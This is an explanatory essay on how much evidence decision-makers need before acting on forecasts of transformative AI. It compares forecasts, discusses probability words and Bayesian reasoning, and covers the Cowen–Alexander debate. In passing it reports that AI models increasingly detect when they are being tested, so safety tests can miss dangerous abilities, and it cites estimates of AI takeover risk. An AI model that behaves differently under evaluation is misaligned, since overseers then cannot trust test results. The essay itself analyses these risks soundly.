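# How much evidence to require before acting on forecasts of transformative AI

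## What the forecasts say and what acting on them means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society would be at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. The definition covers only these effects, not how a system works or how it scores on tests. People could therefore confirm its arrival only by looking at changes in production, work and everyday life, not by examining a model in a laboratory.

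Forecasters disagree by decades about when transformative AI might arrive, and some doubt that it will arrive in any period worth planning for. Governments, AI companies and investors have to judge how much evidence is enough for each decision before anyone knows which forecasters are right. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because people often quote a forecast of one event as if it were a forecast of another.

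### Four separate events

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a level of ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Language models drafted the study, and human researchers checked and revised it. *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses AGI to mean AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

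On either definition, AGI could exist for years before it changed very much, because employers have to adopt it, regulators have to allow it, and somebody has to fit it to each job. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which requires people to put the machines to use, was 2116. Wording alone can move such answers by ten to fifteen years, according to the same study, but that is far less than the 69 years between these two medians. The Astral Codex Ten post gives a much shorter delay, with an even chance of AGI by 2034 and then an even chance that AI does half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of that. Adding medians is not strictly valid, but doing so here suggests the mid-2040s for an economic change that a reader might otherwise date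 to 2034.

An AI could automate AI research without being AGI, since it might still be bad at law or nursing. Forecasters care about such an AI because it might build better AI, which would in turn build better AI, a process they call recursive self-improvement. If that process ran fast, AGI and transformative AI could follow closely, but people disagree about whether it would. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, noted that some people expect the resulting acceleration to be economically transformative while others are sceptical. To find out where they disagree, it ran a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records in forecasting).

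Forecasts of AI catastrophe usually depend on what people do. In lectures that Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and easily as they could. He hopes they will do better. Leaving out that condition turns a warning about one way of building AI into a prediction that humanity has a 50% chance of losing control whatever it does. A person can also expect AI to bring enormous change without catastrophe.

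*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily the most likely year for an event can be confused with the median. It forecast transformative AI, predicting that the impact of superhuman AI over the following decade would exceed that of the industrial revolution. The scenario had the technology arrive in 2027, but Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to clarify that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The two can differ a lot. If 2027 has a 15% chance and every later year has slightly less, 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will probably not have happened by the end of it.

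Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists other things "timelines" can refer to, including the first physical effects, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and visible takeover.

### The forecasts in late 2026

The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also forecast "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work.

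The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. Under its demanding definition, AGI must be a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

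Metaculus is a website that pools its users' predictions. In August 2025, the median forecast for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, with a quarter of the probability before late November 2027 and a quarter after December 2041. A copy of the page that Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026 shows a median of September 2032. To qualify, a system must, among other things, pass a two-hour test in which human judges converse with it by text, image and audio and try to identify the machine. Manifold's market of the same name uses the same criteria.

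The blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* takes the opposite view. It was published in 2025 to put its predictions on record before events could show whether they were right.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI researcher; AI that can automate all white-collar work | Likely in 2027; 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown (attached to the first event) |
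| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median 2050, quartiles 2039 and 2065 | The dates assume that it happens before 2100; AGI must meet a cost limit |
| Metaculus | First general AI system publicly announced | Median September 2032, as of March 2026 | One unified system must pass every test in the criteria |
| Sceptic (*My AI Predictions for 2027*) | AI research fully automated; AI meaningfully self-improving | Neither by the end of 2027 | None attached |

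The first and last rows contradict each other. The middle two can be consistent with either, since a superhuman AI researcher could appear in 2027 without changing most of the world's offices for a long time.

The panel's 2050 is also later than it looks. It is the median among futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives those futures 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so taken at face value the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and the overall chance passes 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This treats the panel's medians as if they were one person's views, which is only roughly right.)

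The forecasters also had different evidence. The panel answered about six months before the AI Futures Project revised its dates. The biggest reason for that revision was a METR report of November 2026. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) summarises the report as finding that the AI company Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. But the date of the evidence cannot explain all the differences between the forecasts, because Zvi read the same report and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

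Naam, a current sceptic, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter pieces of real work than the influential forecasts imply. His argument is about the present rate of progress, so it gives reason to doubt the early dates but does not provide an alternative date. Todd (2026), by contrast, finds in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasts of the previous 18 months underestimated the pace of progress.

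None of the four rows is a forecast of transformative AI itself. The closest forecast comes from another question the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel, about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. It uses a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. If the industrial revolution, the benchmark for transformative AI, belongs with agriculture, the experts' chance of transformative AI by 2040 is 35%, but if an impact like that of electricity is enough, it is 70%.

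The AGI forecast seems oddly low beside this figure, as it works out at only about 20% by 2039. Some of the difference may arise because this figure is an average and the AGI forecast comes from medians. The rest suggests that some panelists expect AI to transform society without ever meeting the institute's strict definition of AGI. Most of the experts (57.5%) predicted that AI would have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

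### Credence and evidence threshold

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, given what they know. Reasonable people can assign different probabilities to the same claim. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk.

An evidence threshold is the strength of evidence a decision-maker requires before taking a particular action. It depends on the action and the person deciding, not on the forecast. A householder who thinks there is a 10% chance that the river will flood this winter has a different threshold for each possible response. That chance is plenty of reason to check the water level each morning, and probably to move the car uphill, but it isn't enough to sell the house.

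This also means that agreement on a forecast would not produce agreement on policy. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts but weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently, so better forecasting would not end their disagreement.

### From monitoring to a halt

The actions that people propose in response to these forecasts range from cheap and reversible to costly and hard to undo.

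Monitoring is one of the cheaper responses, since it will have cost only some salaries if transformative AI never comes. It involves tracking how long a task AI agents can finish alone, how they score on tests that developers have not seen, and how much AI researchers say AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues recommend following several such indicators together, because each is imperfect.

Reporting duties are a bit more burdensome. They require companies to disclose information that outsiders can otherwise only guess at, such as how much of a company's AI research is now done by AI. Companies have reasons to keep this to themselves, including competition and the fear of regulation. A duty that covers every company removes the competitive reason, but it creates compliance work and a law that someone would later have to repeal.

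Contingency plans settle in advance who would do what. Making them mostly takes officials' time, though a plan that needs stockpiles or trained staff costs more. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners already make such plans for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is.

Safety research takes money and, more problematically, years of work from skilled people who could be doing something else. What they learn may still be useful if the forecast turns out to be wrong, but they can't recover the time.

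Release restrictions begin to burden the public, which goes without a product or gets a more limited one. Some companies have already accepted a mild form of this without waiting for proof of danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review guided by over 100 experts, describes how several companies added safeguards to new models released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

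A halt to development is the most drastic response. Lifland and colleagues call for developers to pause or substantially slow down, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A halt would postpone the benefits of the next models, including medical ones. It could also fail in a way that is hard to repair if some developers stopped and a less careful one took the lead.

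Investment belongs on this scale too, although it pushes in the other direction. Shares in a chip company are easy to sell, so a small shareholder who acts on a forecast can reverse the decision the same day. A data centre is closer to the halt, because it is very expensive and the owner cannot recover the money if demand fails to appear. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Much of that could pay off even if AI changes the world less than the industrial revolution did, so it shouldn't all be read as a bet on transformative AI. But it does show that companies make large, nearly irreversible commitments while the forecasts are still in dispute.

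Expensive policies are not always the hardest to reverse. A month-long pause is expensive but temporary, while a badly designed reporting rule might cost little each year and stay in force for decades.

No single threshold can serve for all of these actions. If a government did nothing until it thought transformative AI within ten years was more likely than not, it would not even fund monitoring, which is how it would find out that the odds had changed. If it took every action at a credence of 5%, it would sensibly fund monitoring, but it would also impose a halt on evidence that most people would find thin, and keep the halt in place until its credence fell below 5% again. The harm from acting on a false alarm is very different for monitoring and for a halt, and so is the harm from failing to act on a correct forecast.

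The actions also call for different kinds of evidence. Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security measures to what AI systems can do, and help for workers to observed effects such as job losses. They would keep investment in innovation going regardless of when people expect transformative AI. A test result showing that an AI can run a several-week software project by itself is therefore a good reason to revisit security, but a much weaker reason to start retraining accountants. They also use a forecast of 20% to illustrate that a decision-maker cannot tell from the probability alone whether a proposed action would change it.

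### The evidence dilemma

Even if a government sets a separate threshold for each action, the evidence can meet it too late. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems are improving rapidly, but evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess, a problem they call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too soon may lock in measures that don't work, but if they hold out for firm proof, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they do not say which error is worse.

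Their dilemma concerns the risks of general-purpose AI, systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and it would exist even if transformative AI were a century away. Fast progress makes it harder, because it leaves less time between the first weak signs of a danger and the danger itself. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

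The dilemma hardly applies to monitoring, which is easy to start and stop. It is worst for restrictions and halts, where a mistaken early decision does a lot of harm and a late one may be useless. Waiting may not bring policymakers better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

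## The difference between "it might happen" and "it will happen"

How much evidence a forecast needs depends on what the forecaster claims. The same evidence can justify saying "AI might transform society by 2035" while giving very little support to "AI will transform society by 2035."

### Possibility claims, probability claims and predictions

A possibility claim is a claim that something might happen, meaning that present evidence does not rule it out. In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2016) similarly counts a development as possible if it is consistent with current knowledge. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz, 2016), he distinguishes showing that a hypothesis is consistent with current knowledge from showing that it is false given that knowledge. For many hypotheses, nobody has shown either. "AI might run without using energy"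 contradicts known physics, but hardly anyone has checked whether AI might make fusion power cheap within five years.

John Norton sets a higher bar in *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists*, where he argues that something is possible only if our evidence "positively allows" it. By that standard, anyone who says AI might transform society by 2035 should be able to describe a credible route. For example, AI agents might complete longer and longer tasks until companies find them cheaper than new staff, while the electricity supply grows fast enough to run them. An opponent can refute the claim by showing that something blocks every such route, such as a lack of time to build the power stations, but not by showing only that the route is unlikely.

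A probability claim gives a number, such as a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2035. Evidence for it can include how often similar things have happened, trends, and the forecaster's past record. A single outcome almost never refutes it, since events with a 30% chance happen quite often. Identifying a bad forecaster therefore takes many forecasts. If she gives 100 events a 30% chance each and 70 of them happen, her numbers are too low. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so people can only check her record on other questions.

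A prediction is a claim that something will occur, usually by a stated date. It needs evidence for the date and for every step leading to the event. It is also the easiest of these claims to refute, because people only have to wait. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams made a clear prediction that turned out to be wrong. He extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025).

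### Four steps that are each likely

Suppose that transformative AI requires four things to happen in order:

1. Developers build AI that can do AI research.
2. That AI speeds up progress a lot, instead of stalling for lack of chips.
3. The resulting systems can do most paid work.
4. Companies and governments let them do it.

Suppose also that each step has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The chance of all four is then

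0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

or 41%. "It might happen" is true, because there is a route and no known barrier. "It will happen" is unsupported, even though every step is likely, because the outcome is more likely not to happen than to happen. Raising each step to 90% only brings the total to 66%. For the outcome to be 95% likely, each step would have to be nearly 99% likely.

Adding a date lowers the probability further. If the four steps have a 50% chance of finishing by 2035, given that they all happen, then the chance of transformative AI by 2035 is about 20%.

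This arithmetic can also mislead in the sceptic's favour. Each 80% is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones have, and the steps tend to succeed together. If AI can do AI research, for example, it has probably become better at most other work too. Someone who judges each step as it looks today and multiplies the results will therefore usually get an estimate that is too low. Splitting the forecast into more steps has a similar effect. Ten steps at 80% give only 11%, but that figure is fair only if all ten are necessary and each still has a one-in-five chance of failing after the earlier ones have succeeded.

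Other routes may lead to the same outcome. If another route has a 20% chance of doing so when this one fails, the total probability rises from 41% to 53%.

### What readers hear

Most people don't hear "might" as "present evidence does not exclude it". They hear a probability, and they disagree about which one.

In the early 1950s, the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which Sherman Kent helped to run, described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Kent took that to mean about 65%, but his colleagues gave figures from 20% to 80%, as Collins recounts in *Words of estimative probability*. Interpretations of such phrases do not seem to have converged since. The University of Illinois's *Perception of Probability Words* collected 2,091 responses and found that perceptions had changed very little since the studies of the 1950s.

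The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran a larger test, an online quiz in which over 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated these figures from the data:

| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 5% | 1–20% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
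| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% |
| Will happen | 100% | 91–100% |

Most of these people were native English speakers, and many were highly educated, so other readers may answer differently. They disagreed most about "realistic possibility", although, as Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, it has an official UK definition of 40–50%.

For AI forecasts, the important phrase is "might happen." A researcher may say that AI might take over AI research next year and mean only that she can't rule it out, which is compatible with a 2% chance. At least half of her audience will think she means a 40% chance or more. If another researcher who put the chance at 41% used the same words, most people would understand him roughly correctly.

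"Can" causes similar trouble. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, showed people a spread of laptop battery lives, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and asked them to write natural sentences about it. People wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5, using "can" for the extreme of the range, which is usually an unlikely outcome. But in another experiment, people who read "can" statements thought the outcomes were probable. A company that announces what its agents "can" do may therefore be describing their best result while customers expect a typical one.

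Forecasters who use vague words are also harder to hold to account. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a CIA plan to overthrow Castro had a "fair chance" of success. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked people at a workshop what that meant, and their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, according to *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*. The invasion failed, but no one could score the chiefs' forecast because they had not given a number.

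The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, tries to solve the problem by defining its probability words with numbers. In its reports "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues tested this by giving people sentences from IPCC reports. Readers' estimates matched the intended meanings better when the number appeared next to the word than when readers had a separate table to consult. Adding the number takes little effort, but the writer has to have one in mind.

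### From "might" to "will"

Even a careful reader can turn a possibility into a prediction, often because it is hard to plan for many futures. Betz gives an example from German energy policy. In 2015 an auditor estimated that dismantling the country's nuclear power stations would cost between €29.9 billion and €77.4 billion. The energy companies had set aside €38.3 billion. The minister in charge took the report to confirm that they had saved enough, which would be true only if the cost fell near the bottom of the range.

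Some planners choose the most plausible scenario and treat it as certain, which Betz calls the certainty equivalence fallacy. This seems more reasonable than choosing a convenient scenario, but it ignores what they know about the other outcomes. If the most likely year for an event has a 15% chance, a plan that works only if the event happens that year has an 85% chance of failing.

People who read *AI 2027* as a timetable mistake "it might happen" for "it will happen", because they ignore every year but the most likely one. Zvi worries that some people are doing the same with newer forecasts. A government that did this might put everything into emergency measures and cancel a five-year programme to train inspectors, whom it would badly need if the technology came in 2033. Assuming 2033 and leaving nothing ready for 2027 would be just as wrong.

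Fisher and Severini find the same slide from "might" to "will" in the history of ideas about AI. They separate "strong transformationalists", who think a radical transformation is inevitable, from "weak" ones, who think it is a likely possibility. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge held the strong view. In 1983 he was more certain that technology would transcend humanity than of how it would do so, and he considered the technical process unimportant, so his prediction lacked evidence for the steps. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the weaker claim in 2009. He named two conditions, that current trends continue and that superintelligence is technically feasible, and said that both were likely but neither was guaranteed. Fisher and Severini think a belief in inevitability can still influence the arguments of people who officially hold the weak view, and they cite Bostrom's later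 book *Superintelligence* as an example.

They also point out that if a company's leaders think AGI is certain to come, those leaders have a strong reason to be the first to build it, and their competitors have the same reason. The resulting race could bring AGI sooner, so acting on this mistaken belief might help make it true.

People can also mistake a possible remedy for an achievable one. In 2011 the environmental organisation WWF published a scenario in which the world runs entirely on renewable energy by 2050, and concluded that this was achievable. Betz objects that a scenario can be consistent with everything we know even if nobody can bring it about. Similarly, a scenario in which the major powers agree to halt AI development may show that such an agreement is possible, but a government that wants one still has to find out whether it can get the others to sign.

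### From "not shown" to "it will not"

The opposite error is to conclude that something won't happen because nobody has shown that it will. Betz describes an example in the IPCC's 2001 report, which based its range of possible sea-level rise entirely on climate models that left out the melting of the polar ice sheets. The range therefore excluded higher levels that nobody had ruled out. Forecasters who leave out the effect of AI on AI research could make the same mistake about AI progress.

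The best-known dispute over this error is between the economist Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. They disagree about existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity, not about whether AI will be transformative. Cowen (2023) calls AI "a truly major, transformational technological advance" in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, an essay first published on his blog Marginal Revolution.

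Cowen notes that nobody at the beginning of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. He thinks people are no better at such forecasts now, except over short periods, so he recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific scenario as fairly unlikely.

He also gives a reason to distrust one's own pessimism. It is easier to destroy than to create, so it is easier to describe how everything ends than how a complicated society adapts. People who keep thinking about the future from scratch will therefore become more pessimistic the longer they continue, whether or not the danger is real. If so, the fears that many clever people have argued themselves into are weaker evidence of danger than they seem.

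Finally, he answers the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He says staying on the ground is not an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change that his readers grew up in is ending anyway. In his view, AI at least offers large benefits, including help against other existential risks, and if America waits, it may get a Chinese version of the same problem. He still favours work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and has funded some of it.

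In its strongest form, Cowen's argument is that people know too little about the long-term dangers of AI to give up known benefits, especially as holding back has dangers too. This is different from arguing that AI will be safe.

Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He writes that people had long reasoned this way about AI timelines, although when nobody knows when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon. He says he has trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's case, and he tries three versions.

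Perhaps Cowen means that the base rate is low. Things very rarely kill all of humanity, so without strong arguments we should keep the probability very low. Alexander asks what we would think if astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth. That has never happened before, but few people would call it safe. A base rate also depends on what one counts. None of a hundred major inventions has killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But Alexander also counts about a dozen cases in which a human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one that then wiped it out, which suggests a risk of about 100%.

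Alexander's second reference class is doubtful, since *Homo habilis* did not design *Homo erectus*, and the fossil record does not clearly show that each species exterminated the last. But he only needs it to show that anyone who relies on a base rate has to defend the choice, and Cowen does not defend his in the essay. The objection applies to high estimates too, so it does not support Alexander's own figure of a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction.

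Possible futures are not equally likely or equally specific, so we can't give extinction a 1% chance just because it is one of a hundred scenarios. Cowen's argument is close to this, since he put AI risk on a par with other distant possibilities. Alexander answers with the example of aliens who might be scientists, missionaries or traders, and says that inventing more stories about them does not make us any safer.

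Another problem with this argument is that many different scenarios could lead to extinction, so extinction can be fairly likely even if each scenario is unlikely. An old car may well break down, even though the fuel pump or any other particular part is unlikely to be the cause. The same is true of good outcomes, so agnosticism about specific scenarios doesn't settle whether good or bad outcomes are more likely overall.

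Cowen calls extinction a distant possibility, so he isn't arguing that a scenario nobody can prove has a probability of zero. Alexander rightly criticizes that reasoning, which he compares with doctors telling people early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence of human-to-human spread, when nobody had yet studied the question. Cowen's later position was about who has to make the case. According to the podcast summary in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he said that the worriers need a more convincing argument and are too willing to empower the state over a risk that is "far from certain". This is a claim about how much evidence should be required for restrictions, and a person could accept it and still put the risk at 10%.

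Alexander does not discuss Cowen's reply to the plane objection, which is the best part of Cowen's essay. The reply shows that deciding against AI would carry its own risks, but it does not show that all the available planes are equally dangerous. People would still have to compare them, and Cowen says that nobody can predict where they will land. His agnosticism also undermines his optimism. In the same essay he expects the good effects of AI to outweigh the bad considerably and thinks AI may extend American hegemony, which are the kind of medium-term forecasts he says no one can make.

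His argument from history also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. In *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor points out that engineers can predict that a certain nuclear plant design might melt down, even if nobody can predict what nuclear power will do to society. Some arguments about AI risk resemble the engineers' prediction, because they concern how a system will behave soon after somebody switches it on.

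Alexander has a difficulty of his own. He says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. But somebody might know nothing about whether AI will lead to extinction, to a golden age or to something in between, and these cannot all have a 50% chance. The answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which is the very thing he criticised in the argument from many scenarios. Betz rejects the principle behind it, that one may treat possibilities as equally likely for lack of a reason to prefer any of them. So ignorance alone doesn't support Cowen's "distant" or Alexander's 50%. (Alexander does not rest his 33% on ignorance, and says he reached it by thinking about the question a lot.)

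### When missing evidence counts

A lack of evidence counts against a claim when we would expect to have seen evidence by now if the claim were true.

We can calculate how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. The prior probability is the probability a person gives the claim before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Finding nothing is also evidence, and has its own likelihood ratio.

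Suppose somebody claims that AI already does most of the work at a large accounting firm, and we initially give the claim a 50% chance of being true. If it were true, we would have perhaps a 90% chance of seeing signs of it in staff numbers or leaks, and so a 10% chance of finding nothing. If it were false, there might still be a 10% chance of misleading signs, and so a 90% chance of finding nothing. If we look and find nothing, the likelihood ratio is one ninth, and our credence falls from 50% to 10%.

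Suppose we also start at 50% for the claim that transformative AI will arrive by 2040. Clear signs of it in today's economic statistics might have only a 20% chance of appearing if the claim is true, and 10% if it is false. The chance of finding no such signs is then 80% if the claim is true and 90% if it is false, so finding none lowers our credence only to 47%. Someone who cites ordinary growth figures as proof that AI will not transform the economy by 2040 is treating weak evidence as if it were as strong as the evidence in the accounting firm example.

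A lack of early signs is stronger evidence against a forecast when the predicted date is near. If AI is going to take over AI research within a year, AI companies should already be getting faster, and finding that they were not would seriously weaken the forecast. The same finding would hardly affect a forecast for 2050.

How much a lack of evidence means also depends on whether anybody has looked, and how well. In the coronavirus case there was no study, so people could infer almost nothing about the virus from the lack of evidence. If several teams had followed the contacts of infected people and found no new infections, "no evidence" would have been a good reason to relax. Safety tests on AI fall in between. Testers look for dangerous behaviour, but a clean result is less reassuring when the model can detect that it is being tested.

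The same test applies to Cowen's demand for a more convincing case. The lack of such a case is evidence against the danger to the extent that, if the danger were real, someone would have made the case by now. That is reasonable to expect if existing systems already pose the danger, but less reasonable if it would come only from systems nobody has built.

### Why "it might" is too cheap to act on

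Strictly speaking, people can rule out very little. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, some people feared that it would create small black holes that would swallow the Earth. A safety group argued that no consistent physical theory allowed such black holes to be stable and to grow. Betz points out that there might be a theory nobody has thought of, so the argument does not prove that the disaster is impossible. He still thinks the collider is presumably safe. If being unable to rule out a disaster were enough reason to stop a project, it would have stopped the collider and most other projects.

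If the mere possibility of harm were enough to rule out an action, it would rule out the alternatives too. Continuing to develop AI might lead to a loss of control, and halting might let a less careful developer take the lead. Both claims are true, and together they give a government no reason to choose either course. Betz calls such arguments weak and preliminary because more careful consideration will make them obsolete, but he thinks they may be useful as raw material for better ones.

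Many people would improve on "it might happen" by giving a probability. *What's the worst case?* (Betz, 2010) argues that scientists cannot give trustworthy probabilities for some systems, such as the global climate, and should instead distinguish more carefully between types of possibility. For AI, this would at least separate dangers with a worked-out route from those that are merely consistent with what we know. It would not settle how much to spend on each. A rough probability range, such as 5–20%, is often enough for that, and even people who distrust precise numbers can usually say whether they think something is closer to 1% or 50%.

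AI companies sometimes act when they "cannot rule out" a danger, but they do so for specific abilities they have tested for, and they respond with specific safeguards. A minister who hears only that AI might transform society has much less information. She needs to know how that would happen, how likely it is and by when, and whether the measure she is considering would make any difference.

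## How far present evidence supports the forecasts

Two people can read the same AI test results and make forecasts that differ by decades because they started from different estimates. The probability someone assigns to transformative AI depends on how likely it seemed before they looked closely at today's systems and how much they think those systems should change that estimate.

### Bayes' rule and extraordinary claims

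Bayes' rule is the calculation behind the earlier accounting-firm example, in which the new odds were the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. For a claim H and evidence E, this odds form of the rule is

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 4% chance therefore means odds of 4 to 96, or 1 to 24.

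The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and Bayes' rule makes it precise. An extraordinary claim has a very low prior probability, and extraordinary evidence would be very unlikely to turn up if the claim were false. To raise a claim's probability to 50%, the likelihood ratio of the evidence must equal the initial odds against the claim. That ratio is about a million for a claim with a one-in-a-million chance, but only 24 for a claim with a 4% chance.

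Impressive results can be weak evidence for the forecasts. A record score on a very hard exam, for example, does little to support a forecast of transformative AI by 2040 if AI would probably have reached that score by now whether or not the forecast is right. The strength of each kind of evidence therefore depends heavily on what else could have produced it.

### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

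Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) how good a forecasting method has to be before we should take it seriously. He put the chance of AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

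Many people think such numbers are too wild to be true. Karnofsky did too at first, and he thinks the reaction is reasonable. He suggests it usually comes from a simple way of looking at the claim that makes it seem very unlikely. If a founder says her startup will be the next Google, for example, we think of all the startups whose founders said the same. That gives us a prior, which she can try to overcome by showing how her company is different.

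He puts a 15–30% chance on this being the most important century in history, because AI might lead to a stable civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. The lowest prior he considers for this claim comes from counting centuries. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, a randomly chosen century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

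Karnofsky replies that we are not living in a randomly chosen century. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, we are among the very earliest people, and a civilisation that lasts that long would get started in its early centuries. The world economy has also grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined. He thinks these considerations raise the prior to about 1 in 1,000, which he admits is still about 100 times too low for his conclusion. By Bayes' rule, raising a probability of 1 in 1,000 to 15% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180, and raising it to 30% requires about 430.

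That heavy burden falls on the claim about the galaxy. Transformative AI only has to match the industrial revolution, and at least one other change in history, the invention of agriculture, was that large. Two such changes in roughly 10,000 years would give a 0.3% chance in any 15-year period, and somebody who started from that figure would need very strong evidence to expect transformative AI by 2040. But the figure is surely too low, because it gives the Stone Age the same chance of producing a technological revolution as a world with millions of scientists.

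### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to find a fairer starting point in a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors. He asked what someone should expect if they had gone into isolation when AI research began and learned each year only how much effort people had put in and whether they had succeeded.

The method resembles an old puzzle about how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. The longer the run of sunrises, the more confident you should be that it will continue, although you never become certain. In Davidson's version, the run consists of years in which nobody has built AGI.

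Suppose that AI research had a 1/N chance of succeeding in its first year. Each failure suggests that the problem is harder than it looked, so after n years of failure the chance for the next year falls to 1/(N + n). The chance that the following m years all fail is

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1)

Almost everything cancels, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). The chance of success within m years is therefore

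m / (N + n + m − 1)

Davidson dated the start of the effort to 1956, so by 2021 there had been 65 years of failure. With N = 300, the chance of AGI in the 15 years to 2036 is 15/(300 + 65 + 15 − 1) = 15/379, or about 4%.

The formula can also be used to answer the objection that researchers have been trying for decades and have nothing to show for it. With N = 300, the chance of success in the first 15 years would have been 15/314, or 4.8%, and after 65 years of failure the chance for the next 15 years is still 4%. The same failure lowers the estimate much more for someone who thought AGI would be easy. With N = 2, the chance falls from 94% to 19%.

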